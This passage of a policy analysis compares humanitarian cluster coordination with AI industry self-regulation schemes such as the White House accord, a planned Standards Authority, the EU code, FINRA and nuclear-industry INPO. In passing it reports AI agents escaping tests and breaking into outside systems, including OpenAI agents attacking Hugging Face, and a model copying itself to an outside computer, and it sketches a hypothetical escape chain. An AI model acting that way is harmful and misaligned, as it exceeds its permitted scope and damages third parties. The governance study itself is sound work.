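Outsiders would struggle to detect this. In a letter to Trump, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the administration to publish the framework supporting the June order and argued that it should be developing the framework in the open. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government early access to frontier models. Tests for weapons need some secrecy, but publishing the general rules wouldn't reveal the test questions.

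### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is privately run and funded by its member firms, and AI companies propose to copy that part of its design. Its power comes from a law, the Securities Exchange Act, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to a registered association. In practice, that means FINRA. It can demand a firm's records, fine it, suspend it or expel it, and an expelled firm generally has to stop doing business with the public.

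FINRA also has a federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves most of its rules, inspects it and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. This protects the public from a regulator that is too friendly to its members, and small firms from a regulator that their larger competitors might control.

The Standards Authority, as the three companies now plan it, would have neither. Suppose it found that a member's tests for biological risks were inadequate and told the company to delay a model. The company could comply, dispute the finding and release the model anyway, or resign. If it resigned, it would keep its customers, computers and legal rights, whereas a broker that resigned from FINRA would have to find other work.

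The Authority might find substitutes for the law. A government could buy only from companies in good standing, insurers could charge other companies more, and hospitals and banks could require membership in their contracts. Any of these would make leaving expensive if customers cared enough to enforce it, though a company with a popular model and no close rival could probably leave and keep selling.

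It would be legally dangerous for the members to apply pressure themselves, for example by refusing to supply cloud computing to a developer that rejected the standards. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against an exchange that had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to outside dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The exchange lost even though it had a legal duty to regulate its own members. Private AI companies that jointly cut off a competitor would have a much weaker defense.

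### Who could penalize a developer

The accord's standard is weak by the three-part test of accountability. The accord lists the subjects a company must cover, but for now each company writes its own minimum requirements, and the signatories have not yet agreed on common ones.

The accord does more to get information to company directors. An outside auditor may discover something that managers would rather not know, and the report goes to directors, who might otherwise hear only from those managers. But people outside the company may not see the report. If they don't, other developers could repeat the same mistake, and a hospital using the model would have no reason to stop.

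The directors are also the only people under the accord with a clear power to act on bad news. They can dismiss an executive or postpone a release, and once they have received a written warning, they will worry about lawsuits if they ignore it. But they owe their positions to shareholders, who may lose money if a competitor releases its model first.

The Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson heads, might have some leverage as an outside agency. It can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it could sue a company that advertised an audit it had never undergone, but not one that quietly let a deadline pass. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the Commission.

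The Standards Authority, as planned, looks better than the accord on two of the three parts. Its members would share a standard, and certified auditors and incident reports would supply comparable information. The third part is sanctions, and Stan reports that nobody has set out what powers the Authority would have. It could perhaps publish its findings, withdraw an auditor's certificate or expel a member, each of which works mainly through reputation. It could be weaker than the accord in one respect, because a president who publicly committed six companies to a list of deadlines can embarrass them in a way that a body they created themselves can't.

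Companies that sell to cautious customers have a reason to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most when a company can repair the damage cheaply, for instance by running an extra test. When compliance would mean losing months of sales to a rival, bad publicity may hurt the company less.

### The argument over self-regulation

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and said the companies would do more. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also describes it as a positive step toward self-regulation, with questions left open. Desai herself called it encouraging, because until now companies have mostly evaluated their own technology.

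The best argument in its favor is that Congress was not about to pass anything stronger. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that rapid progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. Six auditors by December 31 are better than none, and if some of them are good, legislators will have working examples to copy later.

Critics reply that the accord could make legislation less likely by making it seem unnecessary. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected in October that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). The December deadlines did little to address this, since they set when an auditor starts but let the company decide what the auditor examines.

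Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, telling NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. His point about the consequences is hard to dispute after a test at OpenAI forced Hugging Face to rebuild its systems. But "the only way" is too strong. Liability punishes a company after it has hurt someone, and a court may need years to decide who was responsible. An audit can find the fault earlier, and if the company ignores the report, anyone who later sues could use it as evidence.

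Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the developer Cohere, complained about who takes part, accusing the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these companies and would lose if they wrote rules that only they could afford to follow, which is also why his warning deserves attention. Clusters had the same problem when large, established agencies voted on whether to fund small ones. Desai also fears that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers.

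Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a compromise in response to an earlier proposal that AI executives made to G7 leaders in June. The executives proposed a common framework in which governments would share some oversight responsibilities with the companies. The article recommends that governments accept the offer on condition that they and civil society help write the standards, and that the standards are enforceable. Under these conditions, the Standards Authority would give outsiders a vote, which would answer Gomez, and its standards would have legal force, which would at least partly answer Pascal. The stalled executive order shows how difficult it is to make such standards enforceable in Washington.

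### Two routes backed by law

The European Union has combined law with voluntary rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes in detail how a company can meet these duties. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

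Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Musk's company, then called xAI, accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The table shows how unevenly the large American companies have joined the arrangements.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planning the Standards Authority | EU code by August 2025 |
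| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Member | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Signed | No | Refused |
| SpaceXAI | Not a member | Signed | No | Safety chapter only |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | No | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Member | Did not sign | No | Signed |
| Microsoft | Member | Did not sign | No | Signed |

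A company that stays out of the accord has no obligations under it. Meta, by contrast, rejected the code but must still comply with the AI Act and find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to sign the code, as following it gives them a clearer idea of what the regulator will accept.

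The safety chapter also has a counterpart to the accord's outside auditor. Signatories agree to let qualified independent evaluators assess their most powerful models, unless a model is sufficiently similar to a safe existing one or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. These exceptions are fairly generous, but a regulator can ask a company to justify using them, a role no one has under the accord.

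The EU's approach has its own weaknesses. The code took many months to negotiate, while the abilities of AI models changed considerably every few months. The EU has set a maximum fine, but it is unclear how often the Commission will impose fines, especially on American companies, whose government objects to European regulation of technology.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI, according to ML Strategies. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to every developer the law covers, whereas the accord applies only to companies that sign it and commits them to hiring an auditor once.

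The date is a serious drawback because companies may release several generations of models before the first compulsory audit. The law might also not survive in its present form until then. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and some members of Congress have tried to override those laws. If the audit requirement takes effect, the accord's auditors could have about a year of practice by then, and Illinois could learn from what they found.

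Illinois could also give the Standards Authority some of the power it lacks. If the state accepted only audits by firms the Authority had certified, an auditor that lost its certificate would lose its business, and a developer would need an auditor approved by the Authority to comply with the law. FINRA's authority comes from a similar arrangement, in which a private body sets rules and the government gives firms a strong reason to follow them. Illinois would have good reason to ask first for the powers the SEC has over FINRA, including the right to inspect the Authority and reject its rules.

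## Coordination failures that recur across the cases

A law like the one in Illinois might eventually give the planned Standards Authority power over AI developers. Cluster leads have worked without such power for twenty years, and many of their problems also appear among AI companies.

A failure counts as recurring if it appears in at least one aid case and at least one AI case and has an identifiable cause. This leaves out some serious problems. Clusters lose what they have learned when coordinators change every few weeks, but none of the AI cases has this problem. Antitrust law makes AI companies wary of cooperating but doesn't affect clusters. Warnings failed to reach the people in charge at OpenAI and in several lead agencies, but those failures occurred within organizations, not between them.

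One case from each field is enough to show that a failure can occur in both, but not that it is common in either. The evidence on AI is also less independent. Outside evaluators have studied humanitarian clusters since 2007, while much of what the public knows about cooperation among AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Some AI arrangements are still only plans, so they can show a risk of failure but not an actual one.

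### A lead with duties but no power or budget

Members of a group may want someone to be responsible for the result, but they don't want to take orders or pay for another organization's staff. So they give the lead duties but little authority or funding. Cluster leads are in this position, and OCHA expected most clusters to lack even a dedicated coordinator by the end of 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum can't direct its members either, and its budget is small. The comparison is only partial, because the Forum never agreed to take responsibility for its members' safety. The Standards Authority would be a closer match, because its founders want it to set standards but have announced no powers to enforce them. It doesn't exist yet, so this is a risk rather than an observed failure.

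WFP's logistics cluster largely avoided the problem by providing a service that other organizations wanted.

### A lead with a stake in the outcome

The organizations with the most money and expertise are the obvious candidates to lead, and they often have the most to gain or lose from what the group decides. UNHCR and IOM were both in this position in Bangladesh.

Knox Clarke and Campbell found that clusters coordinated better when the coordinator was independent of the lead agency, and when the agency kept its own priorities, including any role in funding members, out of the cluster. They also found that a cluster needed strong support from its lead agency. Independence and support are hard to combine, because an agency has less reason to pay for a coordinator who won't favor it.

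AI companies have a stronger version of the same conflict of interest. Employees of the member companies make up the Forum's board, and three developers plan to found the body that would set standards for their own models. Nobody has shown that this conflict has changed a decision, though an outsider probably couldn't tell if it had. METR avoided part of the conflict at OpenAI by refusing payment, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate.

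### A duty to fill gaps that becomes a duty to ask

The cluster leads' duty to be "provider of last resort" acquired so many exceptions that it became a promise to ask somebody else to fill the gaps. Nobody can know in advance what filling every gap will cost, so a careful organization adds exceptions before it promises to do so.

No AI developer has promised to fill gaps that others leave, and the nearest parallels are promises companies have made about their own conduct. The EU code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it searches for an evaluator and finds nobody suitable. Stan reports that the White House timetable commits each company only to "aim to hold" a meeting of independent directors to review compliance. Both examples rest only on the wording of these documents, and no company is known to have relied on either, so this is the weakest match of the nine.

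Aid agencies in Bangladesh did better before the 2018 monsoon, when they prepared safer land themselves.

### Information kept back for money or advantage

Aid agencies kept doing their own needs assessments partly because some information is worth more to an organization when its competitors don't have it.

An AI company that tells its rivals about a weakness helps them and may embarrass itself. Meta confirmed its model's break-in only after a journalist had the story, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. But the companies' motives are unknown, and legal caution or ignorance could explain either case. Outsiders rarely learn about weaknesses that companies successfully withhold, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that withholding is rare.

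Organizations have avoided this failure mostly where they had little to lose by disclosing information, as with the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme and the joint statement on cryptography. Anthropic's search of its own test records is a better counterexample, because the results were embarrassing.

### Standards that nobody monitors

Organizations can easily agree to a standard if nobody will check whether they follow it. Checking takes money and can strain relations, which is why cluster coordinators didn't want to "police" their members. The AI companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 could agree even more easily, because each judged its own compliance.

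The Core Humanitarian Standard avoids this problem for its certified organizations. But they volunteered for certification, so they may be the ones that least needed checking. The EU, by contrast, can check AI developers whether or not they volunteer.

### Forums and pledges that multiply

Anyone with enough prestige can start a forum and get credit for it immediately, but closing one offends the people who attend it. Agencies in Cox's Bazar struggled to merge their many working groups, and the number of clusters fell only after funding collapsed.

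In autumn 2026, AI companies and governments quickly produced new pledges and forums. Stan reports that on September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. The Standards Authority was reported the same week, and the White House accord followed on September 29.

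In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the British institute's plans to develop best practice with the companies. The institute said it was not trying to mandate requirements, though the results could later inform formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum had been commenting since September 2025 on plans for another testing standard, from the US standards agency NIST. On December 4, 2026, the Forum announced its own technical committee.

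The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, launched the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence that same day. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation ran confidential talks afterwards. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The ten principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

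It is unclear what any company promised. The Ditchley Foundation names participants, not signatories, and denies any aim to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, refers to signatories but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principles bind them. The same article calls the White House deadlines "binding", although the companies' promises are voluntary. LaCasse was writing for specialists in privacy and AI governance, so a hospital manager trying to work out which promises a supplier must keep would find it even harder.

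Another agreement may follow. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in January 2027, and ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester.

Some of this variety is useful. The Dumfries House talks included Microsoft and Amazon, which hadn't signed the White House accord, and the king doesn't compete with the companies he invited. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI saw "a certain sort of cachet" in going to Buckingham Palace, where the launch took place. A committee on incident reports presumably has that appeal for few executives.

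In aid work, the main problem with having too many forums is the time they take, because a small charity can't send someone to five meetings a week. A large AI developer can easily send people to every meeting. The greater danger with AI is that a company will answer questions about an old promise by pointing to a new one. There is no clear example of this yet, so the evidence that pledges are multiplying is much better than the evidence that having more of them does harm.

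### Agreement on details but not on purpose

Clusters in DR Congo and Chad agreed on supplies but not on whom to help, because whom to help depends on why each organization exists, and staff cannot compromise on that.

A joint strategy doesn't necessarily expose such a disagreement, because members can write one without choosing between their purposes. Knox Clarke and Campbell found that cluster members usually planned their own activities first and then combined them into a common document, so that "the strategy is guided by the activities, and not the other way around."

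AI companies have agreed on the narrow question of how to rate jailbreaks, and they helped write very general principles at Dumfries House. They have not agreed on when a danger should lead a company to delay a model if a rival is about to release one. They also don't share a view of what they are trying to build. LaCasse reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the gathering that AI should be a tool and not a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity", but the Ditchley Foundation acknowledges that the principles can't resolve what AI's "ultimate form" should be.

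Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes a race among companies and countries that "is being run without rules". Microsoft, which is in the race, wants governments to run compulsory tests on the most advanced models before release. It evidently doesn't expect the competitors to agree on rules themselves. Part of the reason is antitrust law, which aid agencies can't cite to explain their own coordination failures.

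UNHCR and WFP did settle a conflict of this kind in South Sudan, where the new rule probably changed little for most refugees.

### Affected people and smaller organizations left out

A few similar organizations can usually agree more easily than a large, varied group, so the founders of a forum tend to invite organizations like their own. Haitians had little part in the clusters after the earthquake, and local NGOs elsewhere still hold few leadership roles. Knox Clarke and Campbell add that national organizations often saw little value in taking part, which makes sense if the meetings bring them neither money nor influence.

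Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, limited the Forum's membership to frontier developers. That rule excludes hospitals and other deployers, and most of the companies that AI agents might break into. Hugging Face was not a member when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The Dumfries House talks included people from universities and civil society, but the talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much these people changed the text.

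Knox Clarke and Campbell found that group decisions in clusters were better than decisions by one person, and no slower. This gives a coordinator reason to hesitate before deciding alone to save time. It doesn't prove that fifty members can decide as quickly as six, so it only partly answers the usual defense of small groups, which is that they are faster. In the Haitian neighborhood of Bristout-Bobin, working with a local committee didn't slow the aid distribution.

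### Problems that fall between bodies

The founders of each body define its job by what concerns them most, and often nobody is responsible for finding the problems they all missed. Internally displaced people fell into such a gap, as did most Rohingya refugees.

California's reporting law did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Forum's agreement does not cover a wrong dose from a hospital's chatbot, and neither the White House accord nor the Dumfries House Principles clearly makes anyone responsible for handling it.

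The clusters are the best evidence that coordinators can fix this failure, since the IASC created them to fill gaps that a review had found. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten similar gaps in the rules for AI. Five concern information: access to models, independent verification, safety evidence before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Another is the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee can recommend filling these gaps, but it can't assign the work to anyone.

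### The nine failures compared

| Failure | Cause | Aid case | AI case | Strength of the AI evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead without power or budget | Members want results but no superior | Cluster leads | Frontier Model Forum, planned Standards Authority | Partial match and a risk |
| Lead with a stake | The strongest candidates have interests of their own | UNHCR and IOM in Bangladesh | The Forum's board, the Authority's founders | Clear conflict, no proven effect |
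| Duty to fill gaps becomes a duty to ask | Open-ended promises need exceptions | Provider of last resort | Search for an evaluator under the EU code | Thin, wording only |
| Information kept back | Sharing helps competitors | Separate needs assessments | Late or missing disclosure by Meta and OpenAI | Fair, but motives unknown |
| Standards not monitored | Checking is costly and unwelcome | Clusters' technical standards | Seoul promises of 2024 | Good |
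| Forums and pledges multiply | Starting a forum is easier than closing one | Working groups in Cox's Bazar | Pledges of autumn 2026 | Good on numbers, thin on harm |
| Conflicts of purpose left open | Staff can't bargain away an organization's purpose | Status or need in DR Congo and Chad | No agreement on when to delay a model | Good, but antitrust law is also a cause |
| Affected people and small organizations left out | Similar organizations agree more easily | Haiti | Deployers and Hugging Face outside the Forum | Good |
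| Problems fall between bodies | Each body defines its own job | Internally displaced people | The July break-in and California's law | Good |

### How one failure leads to another

Imagine that in March, testers at a developer notice that its AI agents have escaped from a test through a tool for downloading software. Nobody is hurt, so no law requires a report. The developer could warn its competitors through an industry forum, but its next model comes out in April and the news would be embarrassing, so it repairs the tool and keeps quiet. The forum's staff can't ask about the escape because they don't know it happened. Even if they knew, they couldn't require the developer to answer.

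In June the forum publishes a standard for isolating tests. Its staff don't know about the download tool, so they ask only for "appropriate" isolation. A second developer adopts the standard but uses the same tool, and nobody checks. In August the developer's agents escape and wreck the records of a small accounting firm that has never heard of the forum.

Executives and ministers respond with a new set of principles. The four people at the first developer who understand the faulty tool spend much of September preparing for the launch, so they have less time to look for the next fault.

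In this chain, a gap in the law made it easier to withhold information. The missing information led to a vague standard, no one noticed its weakness without monitoring, and an outsider suffered the damage. The new pledge then took time from work that might have prevented a repeat. Stricter monitoring alone might not have saved the accounting firm, because a better standard in June would have required the information from March.

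The early steps resemble what happened at OpenAI, with one important difference: OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the warning signs, so they can't have decided to hide them. The last step is more speculative, but a similar chain did occur in Bangladesh. IOM didn't have UNHCR's household data, which contributed to a dispute over elections, and three equal leaders then put off resolving it.

### Three ways to govern a network

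Public management researchers have studied groups like these as "networks", meaning three or more legally independent organizations that pursue a common goal as well as their own goals. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis distinguished three forms of governance. In shared governance, the members run the network together. In the second, one member acts as the lead organization. In the third, a separate administrative body runs the network and provides none of the members' ordinary services.

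They proposed that the right form depends on how much members trust one another, how many there are, how much they agree on goals, and how much the network needs skills that individual members may lack, such as monitoring quality or resolving conflicts. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to the nine failures and goes beyond what they wrote.

| Form | Conditions that suit it | Example | Failures it invites |
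| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared governance | Few members, widespread trust, strong agreement, little need for joint skills | The three equal leaders in Bangladesh | Conflicts of purpose left open, standards not monitored, problems that fall between members |
| Lead organization | A moderate number of members, little trust among them, moderately low agreement | Clusters | A stake in the outcome, smaller members left out |
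| Separate body | A moderate to large number of members, moderate trust, fairly strong agreement, great need for joint skills | Frontier Model Forum | Duties without power, a duty to ask others, forums that multiply |

Provan and Kenis thought shared governance would work best with fewer than about six to eight members. The number of relationships to maintain helps explain why. A group of *n* organizations contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six members have 15 relationships, while the forty organizations at the imagined flood meeting would have 780. Even in a small group, a few members may do most of the work and lose their enthusiasm.

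A lead organization saves everyone time but may run the network for its own benefit. Provan and Kenis had in mind leads with influence over the other members, such as a large manufacturer with many small suppliers. Cluster leads lack that influence unless they also fund the members, which gives them a stake in the outcome. The clusters may therefore have adopted the lead-organization model without the influence that makes it work.

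A separate body has no services to favor, which removes one conflict of interest. But having no services also means it can't fill a gap itself. The Forum's staff can circulate a jailbreak, but only the companies can fix their models. A separate body also tends to last, because it has an office, employees and a board. That stability is an advantage when there is one body, but if people create another for every new concern, the bodies accumulate.

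Under all three forms, organizations still have reasons to withhold information. Provan and Kenis observed that organizations with similar purposes can find it harder to cooperate because they compete. This fits two charities applying to the same donor, and OpenAI and Anthropic even better.

The evidence for the theory is weak. *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 studies of networks and found that only six had examined all four conditions. It called the evidence on what explains the different forms "small and primarily anecdotal" and reported that researchers had yet to verify any of the theory's eight propositions. Kenis helped create the theory, so he had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.

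Clusters averaged about 70 partners each in 2024. Knox Clarke and Campbell found no evidence that a cluster's size affected its quality, though having so many partners should make coordination difficult. They suggested that large clusters cope by splitting into smaller groups, as WHO and IFRC did in Haiti.

One study in the review contradicted the predictions about trust and shared goals in networks with a lead organization. The study's explanation was that organizations in a developing country depended on others for resources. Many cluster members depend on others in the same way, as do AI auditors who need a developer's money and permission to do their work.

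## Where AI companies differ from aid agencies, and which remedies carry over

AI companies and aid agencies could have similar problems for unrelated reasons. The argument that the problems have the same cause runs as follows:

1. Cluster members are independent organizations, each with its own mandate.
2. The agencies that lead them cannot give them orders.
3. These two facts explain the failures that evaluators observed.
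4. AI developers are also independent, with mandates of their own, and nobody who convenes them can give them orders.
5. AI developers should therefore expect similar failures.

### Does independence cause the failures?

Most cluster members are as independent as the argument assumes. The main exceptions are NGOs that a lead agency pays, as WFP and UNHCR often did. Those agencies had real power over their members and still didn't inspect them, so a lack of power can't be the only reason inspections didn't happen.

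In DR Congo, better information strengthened accountability without giving anyone new authority. Even with authority, coordination can fail. OpenAI's leaders can give their staff orders, but the warning signs of May 2026 didn't reach them in time.

US nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, each INPO member remains solely responsible for running its own plants safely. But the members promised to meet INPO's standards and gave it authority to press them for changes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the result as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation.

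Independent organizations can therefore coordinate without a central authority if someone has good information about their conduct and they face consequences for ignoring a standard. Clusters usually lacked both conditions, and so do most voluntary arrangements among AI companies. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that AI companies should expect similar failures as long as outsiders can't see what they do and they face few consequences for breaking a promise.

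### Differences that make coordination harder

Aid agencies compete for grants, but an agency that shares its survey rarely risks going out of business. Trout describes AI development as a race for market share in which a startup that falls behind may lose its investors. He thinks founders feel this danger more vividly than the small chance of causing a disaster. Rivalry has even affected safety policies. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's position allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without them.

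AI companies also have more information to protect from competitors than aid agencies do. An inspector who examines an unreleased model learns much of what a rival would like to know, while a visit to a shelter project reveals little that a competing charity could use.

Harm to outsiders makes some AI problems harder and others easier. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt strangers, because customers can leave. A hospital can change suppliers if its chatbot gives bad advice, but Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's test.

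AI also changes faster than the institutions that might check it. Clusters could spend four months agreeing on a basket of relief items because people would still need the same items, such as blankets, the following year. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Mengesha points out that nuclear officials share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they can understand one another in a crisis without first debating definitions. AI incidents are harder to classify. If a model copies part of itself to an outside computer but can do nothing further there, developers may disagree about whether that is an emergency.

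AI companies may also disagree about whether the worst dangers exist. Aid agencies rarely argue about whether a flood has happened, but Nvidia's chief executive thinks warnings of an AI catastrophe have no scientific basis. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

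Finally, AI developers have no common donor that could threaten to stop funding them all, as the US threatened the UN agencies. This keeps the industry from depending on one government's priorities, but it leaves a voluntary standards body with little to offer or withhold.

### Differences that make it easier

A cluster has about 70 partners on average, while six companies signed the White House accord. A small team could inspect all six several times a year. The disadvantage is that each company matters more. A cluster can continue its work after losing ten small charities, but an agreement on frontier AI without Google would leave a large part of the field uncovered.

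The bigger advantage for AI standards is that governments can legislate. Aid agencies can't always rely on that, since the government where they work may be a party to the war. Most leading AI developers are based in countries with working courts and regulators. The EU can already fine them, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the beginnings of compulsory outside checks in the United States.

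Some of the industry's leaders want limits too. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree to restrict the development of increasingly powerful models (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar calls to lawmakers and the industry (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). Their motives may be commercial, but a legislature can still use their support.

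AI companies thus have more reason than aid agencies to break a voluntary promise, and governments are better placed to make the promise compulsory. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Developers outside the American arrangements

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or signed the accord. Neither arrangement covers everyone who releases open-weight models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured.

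Suppose the six signatories all stop their models from helping with one kind of cyberattack. If the same gap applies to that ability, anyone could download a model that has it within a year. The safeguards would still be worth having, because software companies could use the time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. But the signatories can't make the protection permanent by themselves.

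A developer can't recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Aid work has nothing quite like this, since a donor can stop a bad water project by ending the grant. Bengio and colleagues say that users can remove most safeguards from open-weight models fairly easily, and that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest protection to undo. Any useful standard for these models must therefore apply before release.

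Chinese and American developers do talk to each other. The Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio and colleagues, came out of a meeting in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Forum's executive director sat on the steering committee. The contributors agreed on research priorities, which is much easier than agreeing on what each company must do. The report says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

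The International Committee of the Red Cross stayed out of the clusters but still coordinates with the UN. A Chinese developer could likewise exchange warnings about runaway agents with American companies without joining the Forum. This would be politically awkward while the Forum's members are sharing information to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The EU has another option, because its AI Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

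### Six remedies

Some evidence from aid work supports each remedy in the table, but none of the AI bodies can yet fully carry out its part.

| Remedy | AI body that could do it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent secretariat that gathers information on performance | Britain's AI Security Institute | A right to see companies' records, and someone to act on the results |
| Separating those who set criteria from those who benefit | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Outsiders with votes, and money that developers can't withdraw |
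| Peer review | Frontier Model Forum | Regular reviews, access to unreleased models |
| Narrow operational standards first | Frontier Model Forum | A check on whether members follow them |
| Outside verification | The accord's auditors | An agreed definition of an audit, guaranteed access, published results |
| A funder, buyer or insurer that requires compliance | Governments, large customers, insurers | Common conditions, and enough insurance |

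The secretariat is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up authority. INPO's experience supports the evidence from DR Congo. The AI Security Institute has three years of experience testing frontier models and doesn't sell any. But it belongs to one government, and American companies might hesitate to give it information that could be used to write British regulations.

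Aid organizations that assessed themselves scored themselves higher than auditors did, and AI companies have at least as much reason to overrate themselves. The accord's auditors could correct inflated scores, but they have no deadline.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which federal agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as government examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who is there every day would be more likely to notice a warning like the one in May than an auditor who comes once a year. But the examiner might become too friendly with the staff, and Congress would have to pass the plan first.

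Peer review worked in clusters while funding depended on it, and lapsed once funding no longer did. None of the accord's four layers of control involves one company reviewing another, although Trump said its signatories would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). OpenAI and Anthropic came much closer to peer review in 2025, when they tested each other's models. The Forum could repeat these tests every few months with all its members.

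INPO complicates the case for separating rule-makers from those who benefit. Its board consists entirely of executives from nuclear companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. An outside council of 9 to 15 people only gives advice, as NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains. Insiders can evidently run a strict regulator when an accident at one company badly hurts the others. An AI company might gain customers from a rival's accident, so the Standards Authority needs outsiders more than INPO did.

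Narrow standards are the easiest remedy to start with, but also the easiest to overrate. Clusters agreed on wages and food parcels without settling whom to help. After its jailbreak ratings, the Forum could write a rule for isolating hacking tests that is specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, the rule could require someone outside the test team to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each test begins. Such a rule might have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins, but it wouldn't help the companies decide when to delay a model.

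Aid organizations have responded most clearly to donors who made compliance a condition of funding. Governments have less of this leverage over AI companies. The safety framework puts the Pentagon's spending on adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025, which is a small sum for companies of their size. Hospitals, banks and governments would have more influence as a group if they all used the same contract terms, and insurers might have even more.

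### How nuclear companies police one another

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies learned that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident. Trout recounts that when the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. This was a bad form of self-protection, but the same fear of shared blame led the companies to accept inspections.

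INPO evaluates nuclear plants, accredits training, studies accidents and helps struggling plants. Its reviews are highly critical but private, and chief executives must attend the meeting about the results. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the head of one power company said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal-fired ones.

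INPO can do more than embarrass people. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News. Its ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. In one case Trout describes, INPO got a company's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

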